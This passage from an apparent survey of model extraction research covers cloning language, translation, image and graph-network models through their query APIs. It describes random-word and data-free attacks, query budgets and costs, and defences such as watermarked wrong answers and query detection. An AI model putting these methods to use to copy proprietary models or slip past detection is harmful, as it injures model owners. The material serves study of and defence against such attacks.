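Fidelity was less impressive than accuracy. On the sentiment task, the substitute trained on random words agreed with the victim on 92.8% of real sentences, so by the two-class formula it repeated about 70% of the victim's errors. In question answering, the substitute's answers to new random queries had an F1 overlap of only 50.5 with the victim's, although it had trained on thousands of queries of the same kind.

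### Why nonsense works

Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering victims on the same data, changing only the random choices made in training. The victims' answers had an average overlap of 90.4 F1 on real test questions, but only 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Many answers to nonsense therefore depend on those random choices. Substitutes trained on queries where the five victims agreed were much better than those trained on the same number of queries where they disagreed, which suggests that the agreed answers reflect what the victims had learned about the task.

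When three volunteers answered nonsense questions on which all five victim models agreed, they gave the models' exact answer only 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 77% for real questions. The volunteers mostly looked for names in the paragraph near words from the question. The models may have relied in part on a similar shortcut, but it explains only a minority of their answers.

The pretrained starting point matters more. Krishna and colleagues trained a second substitute, QANet, whose only language pretraining was in its word embeddings. When trained on real questions and the victim's answers, it scored 79.5 F1, so it was large enough to learn the task. It scored 58.9 when trained with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words, while the BERT substitute scored 86.1 and 79.1. BERT already represents how words relate in real sentences, so it can learn the task from nonsense queries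 without also having to learn the language from them.

The attacker can start from a different pretrained model than the victim did. A substitute based on XLNet, a stronger pretrained model, reached 89.2 F1 when copying the BERT victim. BERT-large was also a better starting point than the 12-layer BERT-base, even for copying a BERT-base victim.

*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows more clearly that answers to meaningless inputs carry information about other inputs. The teacher, a GPT-2 language model, first memorised random labels, chosen from 1,000 possibilities, for sequences of random numbers. A student trained on the teacher's softened probabilities for 80% of the sequences then got more than 60% of the remaining labels right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This student had the teacher's training inputs and detailed probabilities. Krishna's attack needed neither,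 so hidden information in the probabilities can't be the main reason it worked.

### Detecting nonsense and planting wrong answers

Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to separate real inputs from the nonsensical Wikipedia-based queries, using the victim model's internal features. It was 99.3% accurate for language inference and 98.8% for question answering, and it also detected queries made of random words. The API could then return random answers to the queries it flagged. Like the filter that Atli and colleagues built for images, this defence doesn't stop attackers who send natural inputs, so Krishna and colleagues recommended it only for tasks where realistic queries are hard to obtain.

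A related defence lets the victim reply that a question has no answer. A victim trained on unanswerable questions gave this reply to 97.2% of the random-word queries. On answerable questions, the resulting substitute scored 26.6 F1, compared with the victim's 82.1. *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (2020) also got a much weaker copy from such a victim. An attacker can discard the no-answer replies, but then has to pay for many more queries.

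Their other main defence was watermarking, which returned wrong answers to 0.1% of queries and recorded them. Unlike a watermark hidden in the victim's weights, these wrong answers enter the attacker's transfer set. In language inference, a substitute trained for three passes through the data repeated 52.8% of the wrong answers, and one trained for ten passes repeated 87.2%, compared with 2.8% for a substitute trained on unaltered answers. The watermarked substitutes lost at most one point of accuracy. The owner needs access to the suspect model to check for the wrong answers, and the attacker can weaken the evidence by retraining the substitute on other queries or by answering randomly when someone repeats a query from the transfer set.

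### Copying translation systems

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, queried the victim systems with ordinary sentences and trained substitutes on the resulting translations as if a human translator had written them. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

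In trials on the researchers' own German-to-English system, the victim scored 34.6 on transcribed talks, and a substitute trained on the same source sentences scored 34.4. Another substitute, which had a different architecture and was trained on three times as many sentences, all from the European Parliament, scored 33.8. The same measure can also show how closely two systems' translations match. Two models trained on identical data from different random starts scored 62.1 against each other, while the substitutes scored between 63.2 and 69.7 against their victims. The substitutes had therefore copied some of the victim's particular wording as well as its general skill.

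Wallace and colleagues then copied three commercial English-to-German systems, using about 4.5 million English sentences:

| Test text | System | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Original | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| News | Copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Talks | Original | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Talks | Copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

On Nepali-to-English translation, for which there is little public training data, Google's system scored 22.1 and the copy scored 22.0. The best public system had scored 15.1.

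Buying the German translations through the official interfaces would have cost $12,803 from Google or $6,000 from Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that collecting them from a free demonstration page would cost about $10 in rented computing, assuming the provider did not limit requests. None of these figures includes the cost of training the substitute model.

They also used the copies to find inputs that the original systems mistranslated. The attacker replaces words one at a time, using the copy's derivatives to choose replacements that push the translation towards a chosen error. In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google's German version give the temperature as 22°C. When the goal was to turn a word into its opposite, the attack worked on the copies for at least 77% of sentences. Of these successful attacks, 22% also worked on Google, 12% on Bing and 23%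 on Systran. These rates are far below those for Papernot's digits, but the attacker here wanted a specific wrong word rather than any error. Attacks built on an ordinary translation model trained on public data transferred to Google about half as often as those built on the copy.

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) used copies of BERT classifiers to create adversarial examples, and *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) used them to infer private attributes.

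Wallace and colleagues adapted prediction poisoning to translation to make copying harder. For each request, the owner generates 100 alternative translations, discards those that differ too much from the original translation, and returns the one that should mislead the substitute's training most. In one setting, this lowered the substitute's score by 1.8 points, from 34.5 to 32.7, but also lowered the victim's by 0.8, from 34.6 to 33.8. Honest customers therefore get worse translations, and every request takes much more computation. At its strongest setting, the defence reduced the share of nonsense attacks that transferred to the victim from 38% to 27%.

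### Copies that beat the original

All these copies fell slightly short of their victims in the victims' own fields. Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Student Surpasses Teacher*, considered an attacker who wants a model for a different field and has unlabelled text from it. They had commercial services label or translate this text and trained substitutes on the results. The scores are accuracy for the sentiment tasks and BLEU for translation from German to English:

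| Field | Google | Copy of Google | Second service | Copy of second | Copy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, second service IBM | 84.6 | 88.3 | 87.3 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| Financial text, second service IBM | 68.4 | 83.9 | 58.7 | 85.0 | 89.8 |
| Law, second service Bing | 30.4 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Koran, second service Bing | 14.3 | 14.6 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 15.3 |

A substitute can be more accurate than its victim if the victim's errors are partly random. A substitute trained on thousands of financial sentences learns the patterns that most of the labels follow, and can't easily reproduce errors that follow no pattern. An experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added strong random noise to a victim's scores, the victim's accuracy on film reviews fell from 87.9% to 78.1%, but the substitute's fell only from 90.4% to 88.0%.

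The substitute's pretraining may explain part of its gain over the commercial services, whose models are unknown, but it can't explain all of it. On financial text, a BERT substitute also outperformed a BERT victim, 83.6% to 74.9%.

Copying several victim models helps when they make different mistakes. If one gives a sentence a 0.9 probability of being positive and another gives it 0.4, a substitute trained on both answers does best by predicting their average, 0.65. On legal text, where Google was almost four points worse than Bing, the combined copy did worse than the copy of Bing alone.

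Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which bounds the substitute's error in the new field:

$$e_{\text{new}}(S) \le e_{\text{old}}(V) + 2d + m.$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}(V)$ is the victim's error in its own field, $d$ measures how much the text of the two fields differs, and $m$ measures how far the substitute's answers differ from the victim's. The bound explains why a close copy can't be much worse than its victim, but not why the copy is better, because the bound is lowest for an identical copy, which has $m = 0$.

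*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* attributes the result to optimised queries, but Xu and colleagues used existing datasets without selecting from them. The gains were small where the task was hard. In a test on the Koran with their own translation models, one copy scored 10.30 and its victim scored 10.33. Buying translations of legal text from Bing cost $3,396, compared with an estimated $1.6 million for human translators.

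### What held up for large language models

Random-word queries worked well only when the attacker could make many queries. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) allowed only a few hundred queries, with label-only access, and found that random words did not work well. Random Wikipedia sentences produced unbalanced labels, with a hate-speech detector giving one label about 30 times as often as the other. With 191 such queries, the substitute agreed with the detector on 45.2% of test sentences in every run, which suggests that it gave every sentence the same label. Dai and colleagues instead used a public language model to pick out Wikipedia sentences that resembled hate speech, then chose a varied subset, which raised agreement to 75.8%.

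Attacks on large language models mostly use meaningful questions. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks, none of which relies on random words. Nonsense text has been useful in cooperative training, however, as Krishna and colleagues suggested it might be. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) reports that small language models learn better when they also train on a larger model's predictions for altered text.

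Later work also suggests that the attacker's pretrained model matters. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitating a chat model copies its style more readily than its factual knowledge or problem-solving ability, which depend on the base model. A capable base model can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024) tests an attack on German-to-English translation with only 16 queries, whereas Wallace and colleagues used millions to train a translator from scratch.

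An accurate substitute can still have low fidelity to its victim. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, an attack that kept only the victim's final answers produced one of the most accurate substitutes, but its wording resembled the victim's least. More queries did not reliably help, and one attack produced a markedly less accurate copy with 10,000 queries than with 1,000.

The defences have fared much as Krishna and colleagues feared. Liu and colleagues found that detectors recognised queries built from templates but could hardly distinguish natural questions from ordinary traffic. Newer watermarks, which hide a statistical signal in the wording of many responses, have been less dependable than the planted wrong answers of 2019, and the signal often failed to reach the substitute. Altering responses to spoil the attacker's training worked against some attacks and barely affected others.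 As with Wallace's defence, honest users also receive the altered responses, a drawback that Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*.

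## 2020 onward: attacks that need no data like the victim's

Krishna and colleagues' random-word queries worked largely because the attacker could start from a public language model. Attackers of image classifiers mostly relied on photographs, and their success depended on how closely these resembled the victim's training data. Truong, Maini and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, measured this dependence on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate, by training substitutes on its answers to three other collections:

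| Images sent to the victim | Substitute's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10 | 93.5% |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 66.6% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 37.2% |

How well these attacks work also depends on the difficulty of the victim's task. When the victim classified house numbers, even a substitute trained on random inputs reached over 84% accuracy.

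From 2019 onward, researchers tried replacing the photographs with noise, images from a generator trained on unrelated pictures, and images from a generator trained during the attack.

### Random noise

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, queried victim models with 600,000 images of random black and white pixels. Their attacker knew the victim's architecture and received all its output probabilities. The researchers discovered the effect by chance and did not present it as a realistic attack.

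| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.03% | 95.93% |
| Japanese cursive characters | 94.79% | 81.18% |
| Clothing | 92.16% | 75.31% |
| Letters in many typefaces | 88.62% | 10.47% |

The clothing classifier labelled only 12 of the 600,000 noise images as sneakers, and its substitute mistook most shoes for sandals. Rare labels can't explain the failure on letters, because the letter classifier assigned each letter at least 3,950 times. Its substitute still gave almost every test image the same letter.

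The type of noise made a large difference. In a smaller test on digits, pixels with random shades of grey led to 11.72% accuracy, and independent black or white pixels led to 76.58%. Noise in which neighbouring pixels influence each other, generated with the Ising model of magnets from physics, led to 98.02%. This noise may have been more useful because neighbouring pixels are also related in real pictures.

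Querying the victim with random noise fails on harder tasks, as Pal and colleagues found with CIFAR-10. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) likewise found in *MAZE* that noise queries produced a copy no better than guessing on that dataset.

### A generator trained on unrelated pictures

A generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. In *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020), the attacker first trains a generator on proxy data, which are public pictures of different things from those in the victim's training data. The attacker then searches for latent vectors that produce images the victim confidently assigns to a chosen class.

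The search uses an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 30 random latent vectors, and the attacker queries the victim with the image generated from each. The attacker keeps the ten vectors whose images bring the victim closest to full confidence in the chosen class, and replaces the other 20 with slightly and randomly changed copies of those ten. This repeats until the victim's confidence is high enough, or for at most ten rounds. The attacker then trains the substitute on the resulting images and the victim's probabilities for them.

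Bărbălău and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.5% accuracy, using fewer and fewer of CIFAR-100's classes as proxy data:

| Proxy classes | Knockoff Nets, same pictures | Generator and search |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 69.9% |

The generator helped most when the attacker's data had little variety. It also worked when trained on pictures unrelated to the victim's. In another test, the victim distinguished ten species of monkey with 77.4% accuracy, and a substitute made using a generator trained on celebrities' faces reached 69.4%. Without the evolutionary search, the substitute reached only 57.3%.

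The victim's labels for these images can look wrong to a person. One search that started from a picture of a cat ended with a cat among leaves and branches, which the victim classified as a common squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence. Training photographs of that species often showed it in trees.

Bărbălău and colleagues did not try to limit queries. With the settings above, a single training image can take 230 queries: 30 for the first set of vectors and 20 for each of ten rounds.

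### A generator that learns during the attack

MAZE and Truong and colleagues' attack, DFME, do without proxy data. Both adapt a method that model owners had used for distillation when the original training data was unavailable. It resembles a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. Here there are no real images. The generator learns to make images on which the victim $V$ and the substitute $S$ disagree, while the substitute learns to agree with the victim:

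$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L\big(V(G(z)), S(G(z))\big)\big].$$

$G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from a random vector $z$, $L$ measures disagreement, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random vectors. The generator and the substitute both start with random weights, and the attack alternates between them:

1. The generator makes a batch of images, and the attacker adjusts its weights to increase the disagreement on them.
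2. The generator makes five new batches, and after each one the attacker adjusts the substitute's weights to reduce the disagreement.
3. The attacker repeats both steps until the query budget runs out.

As the substitute learns, it comes to agree with the victim on earlier images, and the generator has to find new ones that cause disagreement. The substitute can then forget what it learned from the earlier images. MAZE counters this with experience replay, which retrains the substitute on stored queries and answers without querying the victim again. Replay raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

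### Estimating the victim's gradient

Training the substitute is straightforward, because the victim's answers are fixed targets. To train the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement changes with the generator's weights $\theta$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta},$$

where $x$ is the generated image. The attacker owns the generator and can compute the second factor exactly. The first depends on how the victim's answer responds to each pixel, which an API does not reveal.

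Both attacks therefore use zeroth-order gradient estimation, which works out slopes from a function's values alone. The attacker moves the image a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a random direction $u_i$, queries the victim again, and sees how much the disagreement has changed. With $m$ directions and an image of $d$ numbers, the forward-difference estimate is

$$\hat{\nabla}_x L = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d \, \frac{L(x + \varepsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\varepsilon} \, u_i.$$

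If a step of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ raises the disagreement from 0.500 to 0.502, the slope in that direction is 2, and the attacker trains the generator to change its image in that direction. If the disagreement falls, the attacker trains it to change the image in the opposite direction. Estimating the slope for the image is much easier than for the generator's weights, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the generator has millions of weights.

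Each estimate takes $m + 1$ queries, one for the original image and one for each direction. Training the substitute takes one query per image. MAZE uses batches of 128 images and $m = 10$, so a full round takes

$$128 \times (11 + 5) = 2{,}048$$

queries, and only 5 in every 16 train the substitute. DFME uses $m = 1$, which raises that share to 5 in 7.

A single random direction ($m = 1$) gives a very poor estimate of the gradient, because in 3,072 dimensions it is nearly at right angles to the true one, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Yet Truong and colleagues reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 10 million queries at $m = 1$, compared with 20 million at $m = 10$. Each step still has to go uphill. When they reversed the estimated direction at random half the time, the substitute's accuracy never rose above 20%. Kariyappa and colleagues also found that small $m$ worked best on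 easy tasks, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs fell when they reduced $m$ to 1.

### Choosing a measure of disagreement

MAZE measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k V_k(x) \log \frac{V_k(x)}{S_k(x)}.$$

When the two models' answers differ by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence between them is roughly proportional to $\delta^2$, so its slope shrinks as the models converge and the generator gets less guidance. DFME instead sums the absolute differences between the two models' logits, $\sum_k |v_k - s_k|$, whose slope does not shrink in this way. In Truong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this change raised the substitute's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%.

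The attacker receives probabilities and must first convert them to logits. Taking logarithms gives the logits minus an unknown constant. In Ba and Caruana's example, the logits (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10) produce the same probabilities. Truong and colleagues assume that the logits average zero, so they subtract the mean of the log-probabilities, which gives (−10, 0, 10) in this example. The assumption held almost exactly for the three architectures they tested. Without this correction, the stolen model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 73.2%.

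### Tens of millions of queries

With 30 million queries per victim, Kariyappa and colleagues obtained these accuracies, shown with the fraction of the victim's accuracy in brackets:

| Victim's task | Victim | Noise | Knockoff Nets | MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 91.04% | 37.59% (0.41) | 47.26% (0.52) | 82.9% (0.91) |
| House numbers | 95.25% | 77.68% (0.82) | 92.77% (0.97) | 94.32% (0.99) |
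| Traffic signs | 97.43% | 18.61% (0.19) | 89.86% (0.92) | 88.31% (0.91) |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 10.00% (0.11) | 82.56% (0.89) | 89.85% (0.97) |

The comparison with Knockoff Nets is less favourable to MAZE than it looks. The Knockoff attacker sent only the surrogate dataset's 50,000 or 60,000 training images, while MAZE sent at least 500 times as many queries. MAZE's lead is largest on clothing, where the Knockoff attacker's surrogate images were handwritten digits. When Bărbălău and colleagues instead used CIFAR-10 photographs against a clothing classifier of the same type, their Knockoff copy reached 87% of the victim's accuracy.

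DFME reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, which was 0.92 times its victim's accuracy. It reached 89.9% with 30 million queries. On images of house numbers, it needed 2 million queries to reach 95.2%, compared with the victim's 96.2%.

Reproducing these attacks has been difficult. Truong and colleagues got no more than 45.6% accuracy from MAZE on CIFAR-10, about half of what Kariyappa and colleagues reported, and they state that Kariyappa's group declined to share the code. In *MEGA*, Hong, Huang and Chen (2022) ran the original code for DFME, Truong and colleagues' own attack, against a clothing classifier and got only 15.90% accuracy. Truong and colleagues had warned that results could be sensitive to the training settings, and that their query budgets left out the cost of tuning these, which a real attacker would also have to pay.

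An attacker who has a few real images needs far fewer queries. Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 100 of the victim's training images and added a third network, a critic, that rewards the generator for images resembling them. To reach 90% of the victim's accuracy, the attack needed 1.25 million queries instead of 30 million on traffic signs, and 10 million instead of 30 million on CIFAR-10. Papernot's method, starting from 100 such images, stayed below 30% of the victim's accuracy on both tasks.

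### When the victim returns only a label

Kariyappa and colleagues suggested returning only labels as a natural defence. A step of 0.001 almost never changes the label, so the forward-difference estimate would nearly always be zero.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, got around this by using the substitute's gradients in place of the victim's. The attacker can compute these exactly and without queries, and they become more useful as the substitute improves. Their attack, DFMS-HL, first trains a GAN on proxy pictures, or on computer-drawn triangles, rectangles and ellipses if the attacker has none. During the attack, a discriminator keeps the generated images similar to these pictures, while a second term keeps the classes balanced. If $\alpha_j$ is the average probability that the substitute gives class $j$ over a batch, the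 generator learns to reduce

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j,$$

which is lowest when all classes are equally common. This term raised accuracy by about 6%.

| Victim and proxy pictures | Victim | Substitute, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 95.59% | 92.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 95.59% | 85.53% |
| CIFAR-10, drawn shapes | 95.59% | 84.51% |
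| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 photographs | 78.52% | 72.83% |
| CIFAR-100, drawn shapes | 78.52% | 43.56% |

The CIFAR-10 attacks took about 8 million queries each and the CIFAR-100 attacks about 10 million. An earlier label-only method had used 4 billion. Drawn shapes worked nearly as well as ten classes of photographs for copying the CIFAR-10 victim, but on CIFAR-100 the attacker lost almost 30 points by using shapes instead of photographs.

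In MEGA, by Hong and colleagues, the generator cooperates with the substitute instead of competing with it. It learns to make images that the substitute classifies confidently, on the assumption that real pictures also get confident answers. MEGA reuses a fixed set of random vectors and trains the substitute repeatedly on each set of the victim's answers before making new images. When the victim returned only labels, the substitute reached 89.43% accuracy on handwritten digits after 340,000 queries, but only 52.04% on clothing after 480,000, compared with the victim's 91.15%. Still, between 87% and 89% of the adversarial examples made on the clothing substitute also fooled the victim.

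Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, argue that the substitute learns little from images it already classifies confidently. They design their generator to produce images close to the victim's decision boundary and spread evenly over the classes. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes another label-only attack, DFHL-RS, which also generates images near the boundary and reuses them to save queries.

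### Fewer queries and steadier training

*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) trains two substitutes and has the generator look for images on which they disagree. Where the substitutes disagree, at least one must differ from the victim. The attacker can find such images without querying the victim, which leaves more of the query budget for training the substitutes. The attack needed up to 65% fewer queries to match the best earlier accuracy, and improved final accuracy by up to 3.42% on CIFAR-10 and 18.48% on CIFAR-100. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) uses the same idea. *CaBaGe* (2024) replaces the single generator with several and extends the tests to a subset of ImageNet. Its attacker doesn't need to know how many classes the victim has.

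An attacker without real data also has trouble knowing when to stop. The generator's output keeps changing, so the substitute's accuracy rises and falls during the attack. Researchers can use the victim's test set to choose the most accurate version, but the attacker has no such set. Hong and colleagues criticise an earlier attack, DaST, for reporting a version chosen this way. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) addresses the problem by training the generator so that its images change less from round to round. On four standard small-image datasets, its substitutes were more accurate than those of the best previous attack, and their accuracy varied less during training.

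Researchers have also applied data-free extraction to recommender systems and graph networks, and ADA-STEAL copies a medical vision-language model without medical images.

### Text-to-image models as a source of queries

An untrained generator produces noise, so the attacker makes thousands of queries before its images become useful. Public text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion can produce realistic images from the start. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker uses Stable Diffusion to generate 200,000 images from written prompts for each victim, and queries the victim once with each image. The attacker doesn't have to estimate gradients or train a generator, but needs some idea of what the victim classifies to write useful prompts.

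Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, let the victim's answers guide the choice of pictures. Stable Diffusion builds each picture from a latent array of 16,384 numbers. The attacker searches a much smaller random slice of this space with Bayesian optimisation, a method that predicts from earlier results which point is most worth trying next. The search looks for pictures that leave the victim uncertain, and the attacker then queries a group of slight variations on each one. Measuring uncertainty this way requires probabilities. With that access, Thesia and Suthar report these rates of agreement with the victim:

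| Victim and queries | Knockoff Nets | DFME | Stable Diffusion with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 41.2% | 33.5% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 62.1% | 70.4% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 83.5% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 19.5% | 9.2% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 42.1% | 24.5% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100,000 | 60.2% | 46.8% | 65.1% |

The advantage is large with few queries but, on CIFAR-10, nearly disappears at 100,000. The DFME column is hard to reconcile with the original work, in which Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Here DFME reaches 87.8% agreement with 100,000 queries. The comparison with Knockoff Nets is more plausible, since that attack has always worked with tens of thousands of queries.

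### How free of data, and at what price

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines data-free attacks as those made without access to any real data. MAZE and DFME meet this definition, as does DFMS-HL when it uses drawn shapes. Bărbălău and colleagues' attack does not, because its generator was trained on real images. Attacks that use Stable Diffusion don't meet it either, because they spare the attacker from collecting images by relying on a model trained on an enormous set of captioned images that others collected.

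Data-free extraction is supposed to threaten victims in fields where no suitable public pictures exist, and Thesia and Suthar give medical and industrial imaging as examples. But they tested house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects, all of which Stable Diffusion can draw. The model may do much worse at imitating a rare kind of scan.

Most strictly data-free results are on ten-class datasets with images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a random direction gives an even worse estimate of the gradient.

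The price is also high. At Google's minimum price in 2016, attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers would have cost:

| Experiment | Source of queries | Queries | Cost | Share of victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atli and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 100,000 | $50 | 0.93 |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | CIFAR-100 photographs | 50,000 | $25 | 0.89 |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | Generator trained during the attack | 30 million | $15,000 | 0.97 |
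| Truong and colleagues | Generator trained during the attack | 20 million | $10,000 | 0.92 |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Generator with drawn shapes, labels only | 8.1 million | $4,050 | 0.88 |

The victims differ, and Atli and colleagues' copy had the advantage of a pretrained network, so small differences in the last column mean little. The costs, however, differ by a factor of hundreds. *DisGUIDE* estimates an even higher price for 20 million queries, up to $100,000, and notes that this defeats the purpose of stealing a model. An attacker who can find photographs even loosely related to the victim's task should usually start with those. Labeling the 200,000 Stable Diffusion pictures would cost $100, so they are a realistic alternative, though the attacker also has to pay for the computing to generate them.

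Millions of queries are also harder to hide. An owner could look for the images that MAZE generates, which have no clear foreground or background, or for the groups of almost identical images that it needs to estimate gradients. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around a limit on queries per customer by using many accounts.

Individual pictures from Stable Diffusion look normal, so Thesia and Suthar propose a defence that tracks how successive queries move through the victim's internal features. Unrelated requests jump back and forth, while an attacker's search tends to keep moving in one direction. The defence also compares the victim's answer with those of smaller models trained on parts of the same data. Together, the two checks reduced the success rate of Thesia and Suthar's own attack on CIFAR-10 from 84.9% to 21.6%, compared with 61.2% for PRADA, and lowered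 accuracy for ordinary users by 1.4%. An attacker who generates all the pictures in advance and sends them in random order would not produce the steady movement that the defence tracks.

When a company ships its model inside a product, an attacker can query it without paying for the queries or having them monitored. Truong and colleagues note that the number of queries then matters much less, because the attacker can run the victim model on a device they own.

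## 2020 onward: graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies nodes, which are items connected by links. In fraud detection, for example, the nodes can be bank accounts and the links payments. The network's prediction for a node depends on the node's neighbours as well as the node itself, whereas an image classifier's prediction depends only on the image it receives.

Suppose every account has a risk score between 0 and 1, and the network flags an account if the average score of the account and its neighbours is above 0.5. An account with a score of 0.2 that has exchanged payments with two accounts scoring 0.9 and 0.7 has an average of 0.6, so the network flags it. Without those payments, its average would be 0.2 and the network would not flag it. If a second layer repeats the averaging, the neighbours' neighbours also affect the result.

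Real networks use many features and learn how to weigh them. A common design, the two-layer graph convolutional network, computes

$$f(A, X) = \text{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\text{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W_0)\,W_1\big).$$

Here $X$ holds the features, with one row per node, and $\hat{A}$ is a rescaled table of the links $A$. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ mixes each node's row with those of its neighbours. The owner learns the weights $W_0$ and $W_1$ in training. Many experiments use Cora, a graph of 2,708 computer science papers with citations as links. Each paper has 1,433 features recording which words it contains, and the task is to sort the papers into seven topics. A network with 16 hidden units therefore has $1{,}433 \cdot 16 + 16 \cdot 7 = 23{,}040$ weights.

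### Queries that affect one another

In the transductive setting, a model learns from one fixed graph in which some nodes have labels, and predicts the labels of the others. If new nodes join the graph, the owner has to retrain the model. In the inductive setting, the trained model also accepts new nodes or new graphs.

If the victim model makes predictions only about its own graph, an attacker who wants new information has to change that graph, for instance by editing a profile or opening an account. Each change can alter the predictions for nearby nodes, so the queries are not independent. The attacker may also see only part of the graph. For example, someone who breaks into a bank's customer database might get the profiles but not the payments. A social network might publish friendships but hide profiles.

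*Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks* (DeFazio and Ramesh, 2019) presented the first attack of this kind. The attacker controls one node and all nodes within two links of it. For each class, the attacker repeatedly rewrites these nodes' features to look typical of that class and records the victim model's predictions. The attacker also links these nodes to one another to outweigh the influence of nodes outside the attacker's control. The attacker then trains the substitute model on all the rewritten versions together.

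On Cora, with ten versions per class, the substitute agreed with the victim on 77% of nodes on average, although the attacker controlled only 1.7% of the graph. Unexpectedly, training on the victim's top labels gave higher fidelity than training on its probabilities.

DeFazio and Ramesh acknowledged that their attack's conditions were unrealistic. Their attacker knew how often each word occurs in each class and made changes that an owner would easily notice. On a social network where people have hundreds of friends, controlling everyone within two links would take about 10,000 cooperating users.

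### Seven kinds of attacker

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, sorted attackers by what they know. An attacker may have the features of some nodes, the links, or a shadow graph, which is a separate part of the same network complete with features, links and some correct labels. The victims were transductive and returned only labels. The table gives fidelity on Cora and two other citation graphs:

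| What the attacker knows | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and nearby links | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Features only | 82.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| Links only | 80.9% | 60.2% | 72.8% |
| Shadow graph only | 79.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| Shadow graph, features and nearby links | 79.0% | 73.6% | 83.7% |
| Shadow graph and features | 80.7% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| Shadow graph and links | 79.1% | 73.1% | 81.3% |

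In the first three rows, the victim trained on the whole graph and the attacker could query about a quarter of its nodes. In the other rows, the victim trained on part of the graph, and any attacker with access to its nodes could query about a tenth of them.

An attacker who has the queried nodes' features and nearby links still lacks the neighbours' features. Wu and colleagues filled these in by averaging the known features of nodes one or two links away, giving less weight to nodes with many links. This raised fidelity on Cora from 86.9% to 89.6%. An attacker who has only features must construct the links, using an existing method that looks for links that help a network classify the nodes correctly.

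An attacker who knows only the graph's links gives each node a unique identifier in place of features. The resulting copy can classify only the nodes of that graph. On the Citeseer and Pubmed datasets, it agreed with the victim model less often than an ordinary neural network that used features and ignored links. That network agreed with the victim on 63.2% of nodes in Citeseer and 76.1% in Pubmed.

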